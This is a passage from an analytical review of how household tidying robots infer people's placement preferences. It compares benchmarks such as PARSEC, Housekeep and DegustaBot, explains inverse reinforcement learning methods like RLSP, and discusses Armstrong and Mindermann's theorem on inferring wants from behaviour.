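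The grouping measure shows that the models were better at grouping objects than at choosing shelves. With zero or four objects already in place, fewer objects were in the wrong group than on the wrong shelf. With eight or more in place, the two counts were about equal, as one would expect once most groups already have a shelf.

None of the seven methods used common sense alone, without information about the person, so it is hard to tell how much of the 0.59 reflects individual preferences. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* provides a rough comparison. It had 63 people arrange the same objects in a simulated kitchen and living room, and compared their layouts using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of object–place pairs that two layouts share by the number that occur in either. The average was 0.27. If two people each place n objects and agree on k of them, the index is k/(2n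 − k), so 0.27 means they agreed on about 43% of the objects. The figure was about 50% in the kitchen and 36% in the living room.

Copying a random stranger's kitchen would therefore give a placement accuracy of about 0.5. PARSEC used different furniture and objects, so this figure isn't directly comparable with 0.59. Still, a model could probably get a good part of its score from habits that most people share.

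### Why TidyBot scored 91% on one test and 44% on another

TidyBot placed 91.2% of new objects correctly on the benchmark that Wu and colleagues wrote for it, but the variant in PARSEC scored 0.44. Several things changed besides the move to real people, so the gap does not measure how much harder real people are to predict.

TidyBot derives its rule from a single set of examples, so Ramachandruni and Chernova gave it one of the person's five past arrangements, chosen at random. It also had no information about what was already on the shelves. The examples were easier to learn from in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, where each scenario had two to five receptacles and the model received two example placements for each. In PARSEC, a past arrangement might leave a shelf empty or contain nothing similar to the new object.

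The source of the correct answers also differed. Wu and colleagues wrote the examples and the answers themselves, and 86 of their 96 scenarios sorted objects at least partly by general category. They checked the answers by showing 40 people the examples along with placements by TidyBot and a simpler method. On average, 82.2% of a participant's responses favoured whichever method was closer to the researchers' answers. This is good evidence that the answers follow sensibly from the examples, but not that they match what the user wanted, because the users were invented.

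Real people also arrange a fridge less consistently than invented users who follow written rules, such as putting eggs and soda cans on the top shelf of the door. Ramachandruni and Chernova's evidence for this comes from only one fridge, with two invented users and five real ones. Some pairs of real users were much more alike than others. Seven users are too few to estimate how much real and invented users differ in consistency, but a difference in this direction is plausible because an invented user applies the same rule every time. A benchmark built on invented users therefore probably overstates how well a method would work in a home.

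### The trouble with one correct answer

Placement accuracy treats one place as right and all others as equally wrong. Suppose Ana has two equally good places for a third of her things and chooses between them at random. A model that captured her preferences perfectly would correctly predict where she puts all of the other two thirds and half of this third. Its expected accuracy would be 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.83, and the remaining 0.17 would look like error.

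Researchers could estimate this ceiling by having people arrange the same objects twice, some weeks apart. PARSEC's workers arranged six different sets instead. Ramachandruni and Chernova note that someone with identical shelves may care only that the mugs are together, not which shelf they are on. This may be one reason ContextSortLM was less accurate on identical shelves than on mixed surfaces.

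In the Housekeep labels, different people accepted different receptacles for the same object. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026) combines these labels into a single artificial user, who prefers, for each object, the type of receptacle that people accepted most often. For a pan, this is the top cabinet. A model then chooses among eight receptacles, and only the preferred one counts as correct, although people had accepted up to four of the others. This cleanly tests whether a model can learn a fixed preference, but a model that puts the pan in another place that people accepted scores no better than one that puts it where nobody would.

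*ReRef-3D* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by scoring placements on a tabletop against a region of acceptable positions. An instruction to put one object beside another leaves many positions open, so any position that satisfies the stated relation and is physically possible counts as correct. The best model tested scored about 80%. In this benchmark, though, the instruction determines the region. A researcher can't tell from Ana's past arrangements what else she would have accepted, and has to ask her.

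### Acceptance by the person who set the table

In *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) asked 199 people in the United States a question of this kind. Each person set five virtual tables, choosing from 125 plates, cups and pieces of cutlery, and rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they agreed that the result was their preferred arrangement. The software then shifted and rotated the setting by a random amount, and the person rated it again. Newman and colleagues counted the altered version as acceptable if the rating fell by less than 20 points.

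They measured the change using root mean squared deviation. To calculate it, they slid and turned one whole setting to fit the other as closely as possible, squared the remaining distance for each object, averaged the squares and took the square root. They also had GPT-4o predict settings it had not seen, and measured how far its predictions were from the real settings.

| Deviation | People likely to accept a setting this far from their own | Model's settings within this deviation |
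|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72.7% | 14.5% |
| 0.05 | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| 0.10 | 19.9% | 53.2% |

Newman and colleagues write in their summary that at least 20% of people would be likely to accept half of the model's predictions. This is a low standard, because about 80% of people would reject the setting at a deviation of 0.10.

An advantage of the measure is that people judged changes to their own tables. But they did not rate the model's settings, so whether they would accept those can only be inferred from distance. A random shift tends to make a table look crooked, while a model might lay the fork straight but on the wrong side of the plate, and people may not mind the two errors equally. The deviation also doesn't measure whether the model chose the right objects. Given two or four of a person's earlier tables, the model picked exactly the right object only about 9% of the time, compared with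 4% for guessing among the 25 objects of the right type.

### Strangers as judges

Ramachandruni and Chernova also asked 108 online raters to judge predictions. They chose 36 examples in which ContextSortLM, APRICOT, the TidyBot variant and ConSOR all made different predictions, and assigned three raters per example. Each rater studied the user's past arrangements and wrote a summary of them, then marked any predictions that perfectly matched the user's preferences and ranked all four. The table shows how often raters marked each method's prediction as a perfect match.

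| Rater's choice | One column of identical shelves | Grid of identical shelves | Mixed surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 40.5% | 37.8% | 60.7% |
| APRICOT, without questions | 45.2% | 43.2% | 7.1% |
| TidyBot variant | 21.4% | 27.0% | 25.0% |
| ConSOR | 26.2% | 24.3% | 28.6% |
| None of them | 16.7% | 27.0% | 3.6% |

The groups were small. The percentages in the last row correspond to 7 raters out of 42, 10 out of 37 and 1 out of 28. Some raters who chose "none" wrote that the user's preferences were unclear, so the models were not always at fault. On identical shelves, raters marked APRICOT's predictions as perfect more often than ContextSortLM's, although APRICOT's placement accuracy was lower. It led by two raters for each kind of furniture, which may be chance. On mixed surfaces, ContextSortLM led by 17 raters to 2, which is much less likely to be chance.

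The rankings showed few statistically significant differences between methods. Ramachandruni and Chernova think this suggests that people tolerate reasonable variation in where things go. They may be right, but a study with about 40 or fewer raters per kind of furniture could easily miss a real difference. Their account of which errors bothered people is more informative. Raters accepted most variations but penalised irrelevant objects in easily reached places, such as the bottom shelf of a cabinet, or in places with a special purpose, such as the vegetable drawer of a fridge. Placement accuracy counts these errors the same as putting a mug on the wrong one of two identical shelves.

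None of the raters were judging their own preferences. They had the same evidence as the models, so a "perfect match" means that a stranger found the model's inference convincing. Strangers probably fill gaps in the evidence with what people usually do, as language models do, so a rater and a model could both misplace Ben's teapot for the same reason. Kapelyukh and Johns had people score predictions of their own preferences, which is better evidence of approval, but tested only eight users. Ramachandruni and Chernova could have learned more by asking the 72 original workers to rate the predictions.

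### The right place in the wrong way

Choosing the right surface may not be enough if the person also cares how the robot puts the object there. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a simulated benchmark that gives separate scores for completing a task and satisfying a preference. A robot putting a mug on the table might also have to keep away from part of the table, turn the handle outwards, or use a coaster because the owner likes to protect the surface. The benchmark has 312 tasks and 37 individual preferences. Each run receives a satisfaction score of 0, ¼, ¾ or 1, and a run that fails the task receives 0.

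Li and colleagues tested six models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Without training on preferences, the strongest model, π0.5, completed 97.5% of tasks that came with a preference about motion, but its average satisfaction score was 24.4%. For preferences about how to handle an object, it completed every task and scored 25%. Both scores are a quarter of the completion rate, as they would be if every successful run had received the second-lowest score. Measuring only task completion would have missed nearly all of this shortfall.

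Training on demonstrations raised the model's average satisfaction score across all kinds of preference to 82.5% in familiar layouts, but the score was only 28.4% in new ones. The robot's instructions stated these preferences, so the benchmark tests whether a robot can follow them, whereas PARSEC tests whether a model can infer preferences from past arrangements. A household robot would have to do both.

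### What a high score licenses

A high score on PARSEC is good evidence that a method can use some of a person's arrangements to predict another in the same piece of furniture. Large gaps between scores, such as 0.59 versus 0.28, also help in choosing a method if each method had enough data to learn from. A gap of 0.02 is a weak reason to prefer one method to another.

The score is a poor measure of how much harm a robot's errors would do. A robot that puts away nine objects out of ten correctly has an accuracy of 0.9 whether the tenth is a mug on the wrong shelf or a medicine box within a child's reach. Before letting a robot handle medicines, a designer would need to know how often it places them correctly and where it puts them when it is wrong.

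A high score also doesn't show that an arrangement works in daily use. PARSEC's workers arranged objects on a screen, and they weren't expecting visitors or planning to cook in that kitchen the next morning. Their arrangements, like the Housekeep labels, probably reflect what people consider tidy more than how they live. In a study like this, a model would get full marks for putting Ana's medicine box in the bathroom cabinet, even though her child can now reach that cabinet.

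## Working out the reasons behind an arrangement

Suppose Ana chose the bathroom cabinet to keep her tablets away from the child. A robot that has learned only the location will keep using the cabinet even after the child can climb up to it. If it had learned the reason, it could choose a cupboard the child can't reach. Knowing the reason would also help in a new flat, which won't have the same shelves. But the robot has to infer reasons from what people have done, and usually several reasons fit.

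*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the general name for this problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function and a machine learns to score well on it. In the inverse problem, the machine is given someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

### A lived-in room as evidence

Most methods for inferring a reward function require observing someone act. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a robot can learn something from a room before it sees anyone move, because the people who use the room have already shaped it to suit themselves. In their main example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. A robot rewarded only for reaching the door would walk straight through the vase. But Alice has been moving around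 the room for some time, and the vase is still intact. If she had wanted it broken, she would have broken it, and if she had not cared, she might well have knocked it over by now. So she probably wants it intact. The robot can't infer whether she minds people walking on the carpet, because the room would look the same either way.

Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, use effort to explain how the state of a room can reveal what people want. Keeping a vase intact in a busy room takes care, and few reward functions would lead a person to take that care, so an intact vase suggests that someone wants it unbroken. Dust on the vase is weak evidence of what anyone wants because it would gather under almost any reward function.

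Their algorithm is called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, or RLSP. It describes a room by a list of features, such as the number of broken vases, and a reward function by a list of weights θ on those features. If s₀ is the state in which the robot finds the room, Bayes' rule gives the probability of each set of weights:

p(θ | s₀) ∝ p(θ) × Σ p(τ | θ)

The term p(θ) is the plausibility of the weights before the robot looks at the room. The sum runs over every history τ that could have ended in s₀, where a history lists each past state and each action that Alice took. The probability of one history is a product:

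p(τ | θ) = p(first state) × p(action | state, θ) × p(next state | state, action) × …

The last two factors repeat for every time step. Only the probability of the actions depends on what Alice wants, and calculating it requires a model of how people act. Shah and colleagues assume that Alice is "Boltzmann-rational", which means that the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of the total reward she can expect after it. She chooses almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always takes the best one when it is much better. If Alice didn't care about vases, she would have had no reason to walk around one, so histories in which she did so repeatedly would be improbable.

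Shah and colleagues tried sampling from the whole posterior distribution, found it slow and noisy, and instead had RLSP search for the single most probable set of weights.

### One clear floor

A case with two hypotheses fits on one line. A robot arrives at a flat in the evening and finds the living-room floor clear. Suppose something lands on the floor on 70% of days. A person who doesn't care leaves it there, so the floor is clear with probability 0.3. A person who cares picks it up six times out of seven, so the floor is clear with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.9. Each figure is a small sum over histories that end with a clear floor. If the robot starts with even odds, then

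P(cares | clear) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Now suppose a cleaner came that morning, and the floor would be clear with probability 0.9 whoever lived there. The calculation becomes 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.45) = 0.5, so the robot has learned nothing about the resident. If the robot thinks there is an even chance that a cleaner came, a person who doesn't care would have a clear floor with probability 0.6, and the probability that the resident cares is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. The robot can therefore draw three different conclusions from the same floor, depending on how likely it thinks it is that a cleaner came.

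A toy on the floor would shift the odds further in the other direction. The probabilities are then 0.1 if the resident cares and 0.7 if not, which leaves only a 12.5% chance that the resident cares. That estimate would be unfair to someone who had been ill all week, because the figure of 0.9 assumed a person with the time and energy to pick things up.

### What the robot inferred in small worlds

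Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in simulated rooms laid out as grids. They gave the robot a complete model of the effects of every action and chose the features by hand.

| Room | What the robot finds | What it does after inferring Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | An intact vase | Walks around it |
| Toy train | An intact vase and a moving train | Avoids both, and doesn't mind where the train is |
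| Apple trees | Two apples in a basket, and no instructions | Picks more apples |
| Batteries | A running train and one of its two batteries used up | Puts the other battery in the train |
| Distant vase | An intact vase far from Alice's usual route | Breaks it |

They compared it with two simpler ways to make a robot careful. One penalised any change from how the robot found the room, and the other penalised actions that made some states permanently unreachable. Neither robot picked apples, and neither kept the train running when the instruction mentioned only the purple door. The robot penalised for any change also broke the train immediately, to stop its position from changing.

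The distant vase shows a limit of the approach. Alice would hardly ever have gone near it, so its survival is weak evidence that she was taking care. Similarly, an ornament on top of a high cupboard may be intact because it is precious or because nobody has been up there. The robot had this problem when it knew where Alice had started. When it treated every starting point as equally likely, some of the possible histories took Alice close to the vase, so the vase's survival became informative.

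RLSP also cannot detect preferences for things that nobody had to work for. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the air. Ana may love the morning light in her kitchen, but she did nothing to put it there, so a robot using RLSP could stack boxes in front of the window.

The main difficulty in using the method for tidying is that it treats the present state, s₀, as the result of successful effort. If a mug is on the floor by the sofa, the simplest inference is that someone wants it there. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that s₀ will usually have the highest inferred reward, which gives the robot a reason to do nothing. They therefore add the inferred reward to the reward from the instruction, with a constant λ that sets the balance. Shah and Krasheninnikov point out that the two rewards will conflict in a messy room, and would ideally have the robot ask Alice what to do. The method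 seems better suited to working out what a tidying robot should leave alone. For example, the pieces of a school project are unlikely to end up lined up in the order they have to be glued unless someone put them that way on purpose.

### Simulating the past backwards

A program can sum over every possible history in a small grid, but not in a kitchen. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the sum with samples. They trained one neural network to guess which action had probably led to a given state, and another to guess the state before that action. By applying the two in turn, the program works backwards from s₀ to a plausible starting point. It then simulates forwards from there, using the behaviour that the current weights θ would produce, and adjusts the weights:

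change in θ ∝ (features in the backward histories) − (features in the forward histories)

Suppose the current weights imply that Alice likes broken vases. The backward histories contain an intact vase, because they must end in the room as it is, while the forward histories contain a broken vase. The adjustment raises the weight on intact vases, and the process repeats until the two sets of histories match.

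Another network now learns the features from recordings of the environment, so nobody has to choose them by hand. But the new tests used simulated bodies, not rooms. The program learned to balance a two-legged "cheetah" on its front leg fairly well from a single snapshot of that pose, though it sometimes fell over. The snapshot included the speed of each joint, which helps a great deal. The program scored 4,591 at running forwards after one snapshot, 6,917 after ten and 6,078 after 50, compared with 13,236 for a program trained on the true reward. Each figure is an average of only three runs.

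A much cruder method, which rewarded the cheetah for resembling the average snapshot, was far better at getting it to run backwards, with 12,443 points against the full method's 5,730 from one snapshot. But it scored 6 or less out of 1,000 at balancing a pole, where the full method scored more than 300. In a home, the crude method would mean making the room look like an old photograph of it. That may be enough if someone took the photograph just after tidying, but it won't help with an object that has arrived since.

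Lindner and colleagues describe a limitation that matters more for tidying than for cheetahs. If Bob is too busy to clean his room, the mess is a poor guide to how clean he wants it. They also assume that one person produced the arrangement, but in most homes several people did. The teapot's position in Ana and Ben's kitchen may be a compromise that neither would have chosen alone.

### Many wants behind the same behaviour

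More data would help with some of these problems. But a robot that lived with Ana for ten years might learn to predict where she would put everything and still be unable to infer what she wanted.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions are consistent with behaviour that is assumed to be optimal. Let V(s′) be the total reward that a person can expect from state s′ onwards if she keeps acting as she does. A reward function fits if, in every state s, the action a* that she takes does at least as well as any alternative a:

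Σ p(s′ | s, a*) V(s′) ≥ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives this in a few lines. The reward for being in the current state is the same whatever Ana does next, so it drops out of the comparison, leaving only the expected value of the next state. A reward of zero everywhere always passes the test, because both sides are then zero. Under that reward, Ana is indifferent to everything, and her behaviour is as good as any other.

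Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A reward function that fits will still fit if it is doubled or a constant is added, and neither change affects which arrangement is best. Watching the person in other circumstances can remove much of the remaining ambiguity. If Ana always returns a mug to the shelf where the other mugs are, she may want it on that shelf or with the other mugs. If Ben then moves the other mugs to a drawer, where Ana next puts hers will show which explanation is right.

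That reasoning depends on the assumption that Ana chooses well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop it. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all her haste, forgetfulness and bias. The result p(R) is her policy π, a complete account of what she would do in every situation. They assume that the observer already knows π perfectly. Their first theorem is that

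for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. With that planner, every reward function fits the behaviour, so even perfect knowledge of behaviour doesn't rule out any set of wants. Ana sweeps the medicine box into the drawer when visitors are due, as every row of this table predicts.

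| How Ana acts on what she wants | What she wants |
|---|---|
| She picks the best place for her purposes | The box in the drawer |
| She takes the nearest closed space when rushed | The box in the bathroom cabinet |
| She follows a routine regardless of her wants | Nothing in particular |
| She always does what she wants least | The box anywhere but the drawer |

Most people would dismiss the last two rows as needlessly strange. Scientists usually deal with surplus explanations by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor, and Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this doesn't solve the problem. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any pair (p, R) that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π alone. Three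 odd pairs are barely longer than that minimum:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that grabs the largest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- the same grabbing planner and reward, both with their signs reversed

*Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* describes these explanations in everyday terms: people have no preferences, are always fully rational, or are always fully anti-rational.

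Reversing the signs in a sensible explanation also leaves its predictions unchanged. Suppose the true account is that Ana wants her medicine out of the child's reach and is fairly good at getting what she wants. An account in which she wants it within reach, but is equally good at getting the opposite of what she wants, predicts exactly the same actions. Written as a program, it is longer by only two minus signs. A robot that adopted this account would predict Ana's actions perfectly, but it might put the tablets on the floor because it would believe she wanted the child to be able to reach them.

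In the clear-floor example, the robot reached 0.75 because it assumed that people who care about a clear floor are more likely to have one. If it had assigned a 0.3 probability of a clear floor to people who care and 0.9 to people who don't, it would have concluded from the same observation that the resident probably doesn't care. The formula for RLSP includes a similar assumption, that Alice tends to choose actions with higher rewards.

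### Can people get round the theorem?

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the odd explanations are about as simple as any, given a programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. They conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is much more complicated. Their evidence is that human biases vary in ways that take a lot of information to describe, that people disagree about what is rational, and that thousands of years of study have not produced a simple theory.

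A sceptic can reply that the biases affect behaviour, so any program that reproduces the behaviour has to account for them as well. If human minds work by combining wants with imperfect planning, the reasonable explanation may be the shortest way to generate what people do. The odd pairs would then be slightly longer, since they would have to contain that explanation. An argument like Armstrong and Mindermann's also seems to apply to physics, yet few physicists worry that one could account for the history of the universe with no laws at all by writing every event into the initial conditions.

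The reply weakens the conjecture but doesn't offer much help to someone building a robot. Even if the reasonable explanation ranked first, its mirror image would be only a few characters longer, and that difference is too small to rely on for the safety of a medicine box. The comparison with physics is also incomplete. A physicist who only wants to predict the next event can use any split that gives the right answer, but a robot has to act on the half that represents what Ana wants.

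A more common objection is that people infer each other's wants all the time, and often correctly. Armstrong accepts this in *Is my result wrong*. When a red-faced man shouts at someone and punches them, observers can easily tell that he is angry and means harm. Armstrong attributes this to the similar mental equipment people use to interpret one another, which supplies the missing assumptions. He expects it to work well in ordinary situations and less well in strange ones. A commenter on the post makes the good point that a similar proof would show that computers have no files, because many different descriptions of "files" fit the same pattern of electrical charges. In practice, a rough definition, such as whatever appears in the file viewer, works well enough.

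Both points suggest that the assumptions may be modest and easy to agree on, at least for mugs, but someone still has to choose them. Armstrong and Mindermann call them "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as a sensible want or a reasonable way to act, which observation cannot establish. *Other versions of No free lunch in value learning* notes that programmers who correct a mistake in such a system are often adding their own preferences to it. A programmer who decides that Ana's use of the drawer is a lapse rather than a preference is making a judgment that the data cannot settle.

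We can also look at how someone reaches a decision. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who stays in a hand either because she wants the money or because she wants her attractive opponent to win it. Her action is the same in both cases, but she probably wants the money if she estimates her chances from the cards, and probably wants him to win if she goes by his confident manner. *Figuring out what Alice wants* extends this approach by looking for components of preferences in the brain. A household robot will not have access to Ana's brain, but it can ask her why she arranges things as she does.

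### Four reasons people give

In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, Fashae and colleagues asked people what guided their arrangements. In both a kitchen and a living room, 63 participants arranged a set of objects from scratch and then rearranged an existing layout. After each task, they rated their satisfaction from 0 to 100 and said how much they agreed with 12 statements about what had guided them, three for each of four proposed reasons. The table also shows how the researchers later turned each reason into a score that a computer could calculate.

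| Reason | Meaning | How the computer scores it | Odds ratio for satisfaction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial practicality | Objects go where they fit the room | Closeness to a preferred position learned from examples | 3.01 (1.67–5.44) |
| Habitual convenience | Objects in frequent use are easy to reach | Match between how often people use an object and how accessible its place is | 1.90 (1.17–3.09) |
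| Semantic coherence | Objects used together stay together | Related objects close, unrelated ones apart | 3.10 (1.49–6.45) |
| Commonsense appropriateness | Objects are where most people would expect them | A language model's rating | 1.62 (0.91–2.90) |

Fashae and colleagues checked whether the statements measured four separate things by using factor analysis, a method for identifying groups of statements that people tend to answer alike. They found four groups, which together explained 61% of the variation in the answers. The groups mostly matched the intended reasons, although one statement about habit went mainly with the spatial group, and one about common sense was split evenly between two groups. The 61% refers to questionnaire answers, not to where people put things. Some clustering was also to be expected, because the researchers wrote three similar statements for each reason.

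The last column of the table comes from a separate model for each reason. When a person's agreement with the spatial statements was one standard deviation higher, the odds of a higher level of satisfaction were about three times as great. The interval for common sense includes 1, so the data are compatible with no link with satisfaction. These results don't show that a more practical layout makes people happier with it, because people who are pleased with a layout may be more willing to agree that they had a clear spot in mind for everything.

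When participants explained their satisfaction in their own words, 57% of the responses mentioned spatial considerations and only 7% mentioned common sense, which includes hygiene and safety. Fashae and colleagues suggest that people use common sense to rule out unacceptable places, then choose among the rest for other reasons. This would fit the box-packing study, in which almost nobody mentioned that the objects had to stay inside the box. If so, a robot that set its priorities by how often people mention a reason would give too little weight to common-sense rules such as keeping bleach away from bread.

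The four scores combine into a reward function for an arrangement X:

R(X; w) = w₁f₁(X) + w₂f₂(X) + w₃f₃(X) + w₄f₄(X)

Each f is one of the scores, between 0 and 1, and w is the person's preference vector, with one weight for each reason. The researchers calculated the weights from the questionnaire answers and used a planner to search for the arrangement with the highest reward. They then compared the planner's arrangements with what four selected participants had done in the second task.

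| Participant's main reason | Room | Weights (spatial, habitual, semantic, common sense) | Placement accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Living room | 0.37, 0.29, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.60 |
| None, all equal | Living room | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Habitual | Kitchen | 0.34, 0.40, 0.18, 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Semantic | Kitchen | 0.26, 0.21, 0.30, 0.23 | 0.90 |

Each participant placed ten objects, so one object changes a score by 0.1. The kitchen scores look good given that two random participants agreed on about half of the kitchen objects. However, both high scores come from the kitchen and both low ones from the living room, so the difference may be due more to the room than to the weights. The researchers also didn't report how well the planner did with someone else's weights, so the accuracy could come mostly from the preferred positions and usage estimates, which they had derived from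 the first task. Some of the planner's errors were odd, such as putting a throw pillow in a decorative bowl for both living-room participants and crackers in the fridge for one kitchen participant.

The study gets around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem by making assumptions. It limits the possible reasons to four, assumes that people's reports of their own reasons are roughly right, and adds the scores as though the reasons were independent, although the answers show that they overlap. These are sensible choices for a first attempt. But in about a fifth to a third of the written responses, people mentioned other considerations, some of which, like appearance and the influence of other people, fall outside the four reasons, as does Ben's fondness for his teapot.

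### The mug and the teapot

A version with two reasons, reach and grouping, shows why the weights can matter even when they make no difference to most predictions. As in the study, the score for reach is high when the things people use most are in the handiest places. A rarely used teapot on an open shelf scores badly on reach because it takes up space where something used more often could go. Reach counts most under one set of weights, (0.8, 0.2), and grouping counts most under the other, (0.2, 0.8).

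| Object and place | Reach | Grouping | Total with (0.8, 0.2) | Total with (0.2, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, open shelf | 0.9 | 0.9 | **0.90** | **0.90** |
| Mug, cupboard | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Teapot, open shelf | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.34 | **0.76** |
| Teapot, cupboard | 0.9 | 0.3 | **0.78** | 0.42 |

The mug belongs on the shelf under both sets of weights, so a robot could put away the family's mugs correctly for years while being wrong about what they care about. Nobody would notice until the robot had to put away the teapot, which belongs in a different place under each set of weights.

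With the same numbers, the robot learns little from where the mug is kept. Suppose the family is Boltzmann-rational and chooses each place with probability proportional to e raised to five times its total. The mug then ends up on the shelf with probability 0.95 under the reach weights and 0.93 under the grouping weights. If the robot starts out considering the two sets of weights equally likely, seeing the mug on the shelf barely changes those probabilities. The teapot ends up on the shelf with probability 0.10 under the reach weights and 0.85 under the grouping weights, so seeing it there raises the probability of the grouping weights from 0.5 to 0.89.

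The 0.89 depends on the number five, which measures how reliably the family acts on its preferences. If nobody ever chose the teapot's place and it has stood there since they moved in, the right number is zero and the probability stays at 0.5. If the family tends to do the opposite of what it wants, the number could be minus five, and the probability of the grouping weights would fall to 0.15. We can't tell from the teapot's position which of these numbers is correct.

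The most useful objects to watch are those that can't be kept both within easy reach and with similar things, such as a sieve that Ana uses every day but that belongs with the baking things at the back of a low cupboard. If the tea things move to another shelf and someone moves the teapot with them, it was probably kept there to be with them. If the teapot stays behind, either Ben likes to see it or nobody has thought about it. Signs of effort would help tell these apart. Somebody has probably paid attention to the teapot if it is clean while the jars around it are dusty, or if someone took it down when the kitchen needed painting and then put it back in the same spot, when a cupboard would have been just as easy.

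The robot could also ask, if it knew what to ask about. Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, describes how a system could identify what its examples provide little information about as an open problem. He imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and gets to the important questions long after its operators have lost interest. In a kitchen, the examples might reveal equally little about whether the family cares which way the teapot's spout points and whether Ben would be upset to find the teapot in a cupboard. Most people would know which to ask about first, but they would be relying on the shared assumptions that the robot lacks.

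## Combining many people's judgements into a default

On its first evening in Ana and Ben's flat, a robot has to put away the mug on the floor without any examples of where they keep things. It needs a *default placement*, the place a system assumes for an object before it knows anything about the household. Designers usually build defaults by pooling the judgements of strangers. The same judgements can produce different defaults, or none, depending on how the designer combines them.

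### Ten votes on every shelf

The Housekeep benchmark takes its defaults from 372 people who were given an object and a room and sorted the room's receptacles into "before" tidying, "after" tidying and "implausible". Kant and colleagues collected ten sortings for each of the 4,556 pairs of object category and room type, which took participants 1,633 hours in total. A receptacle counts as correct for an object if at least six of the ten people put it in the "after" column. For about 70% of objects, fewer than 20 of the 128 combinations of room and receptacle passed this test.

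Participants could put any number of receptacles in the "after" column, so Housekeep's rule resembles approval voting, in which voters may support as many candidates as they like. An approval election chooses the candidate with the most support, whereas Housekeep accepts every receptacle that more than half of the participants support, so an object can have several correct places or none. Suppose five people out of ten approve of the bathroom cabinet for a medicine box, four approve of a kitchen cupboard and three of a drawer. The bathroom cabinet would win an approval election, but in Housekeep the box has no correct place. The program that generates test episodes leaves out any object without a correct receptacle in the house. This is reasonable because a test needs a right answer, but it means that the objects people disagree about most are the most likely to be missing.

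An approval also counts the same whether the place is someone's favourite or barely acceptable. Kant and colleagues asked participants to rank the receptacles in each column and used the rankings in one of their scores, but the rankings don't affect which places count as correct. The researchers also told participants to assume that plates were clean and packaged food was unopened, so the default for a plate is a poor guide to where a dirty one should go.

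### How far the voters agreed

Housekeep's participants agreed less about medicines than about tools, and agreement was mostly only fair to moderate on Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means people agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. "Fair" to "moderate" agreement covers values from just above 0.2 to 0.6.

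Kant and colleagues calculated kappa after discarding the two sortings out of ten that agreed least with the rest, which raises the measured agreement. Suppose seven people approve of a shelf and three do not. Ten people form 45 pairs, and 24 of these pairs agree (21 among the seven and three among the three), which is 53%. Discarding two of the three dissenters leaves 28 pairs, of which 21 agree, or 75%.

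Discarding the answers that agree least with the others can create apparent agreement where there is none. If ten people toss a coin to judge each shelf, the expected kappa is 0. If a researcher then discards the two such answers for each shelf, average agreement rises from 50% to about 63%, and kappa rises to 0.27, which counts as fair. The effect in Housekeep was probably smaller, because each sorting covered all the receptacles in a room, seven or eight on average, and someone who disagrees with the others about one shelf may agree with them about the rest. Even so, the published figures probably overstate how much the participants agreed.

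Discarding votes does not seem to have affected the labels, since Kant and colleagues count a place as correct if it gets six votes out of ten. If they had discarded votes first, a shelf with five approvals out of ten could have become correct with five out of eight.

They also tested a simulated robot that had perfect knowledge of the labels. It put every object in a correct place, but on average only about 65% of participants had approved of the place it chose. If people's views on different objects were independent, only about 18% (0.65⁴) would approve of all the robot's placements after it put away four objects. The true share may be higher, because people who agree with the majority about one object probably tend to agree with it about others. A robot that always chose the place with the most approvals might also do slightly better.

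A survey cannot cover everything in a home, so Kant and colleagues trained a model to extend the labels to other objects. They used the language model RoBERTa to turn the names of objects, rooms and receptacles into lists of numbers, then trained a small network to match objects with their correct places. To score a place, the robot multiplied the estimated probability of the room, given the object, by that of the receptacle, given the object and the room. For unfamiliar kinds of object, the model ranked the receptacles within a room well, with a precision of 0.81 against 0.46 for random ranking, but it was hardly better than chance at ranking rooms, with 0.65 against 0.59. When the robot also had to explore the house, it put 30% of familiar kinds of object and 23% of unfamiliar ones in a correct place. RoBERTa is tiny by 2026 standards, so a current model would probably predict the majority's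 answer much better, but the remaining third of participants would still disagree with that answer.

### Rooms that came already tidy

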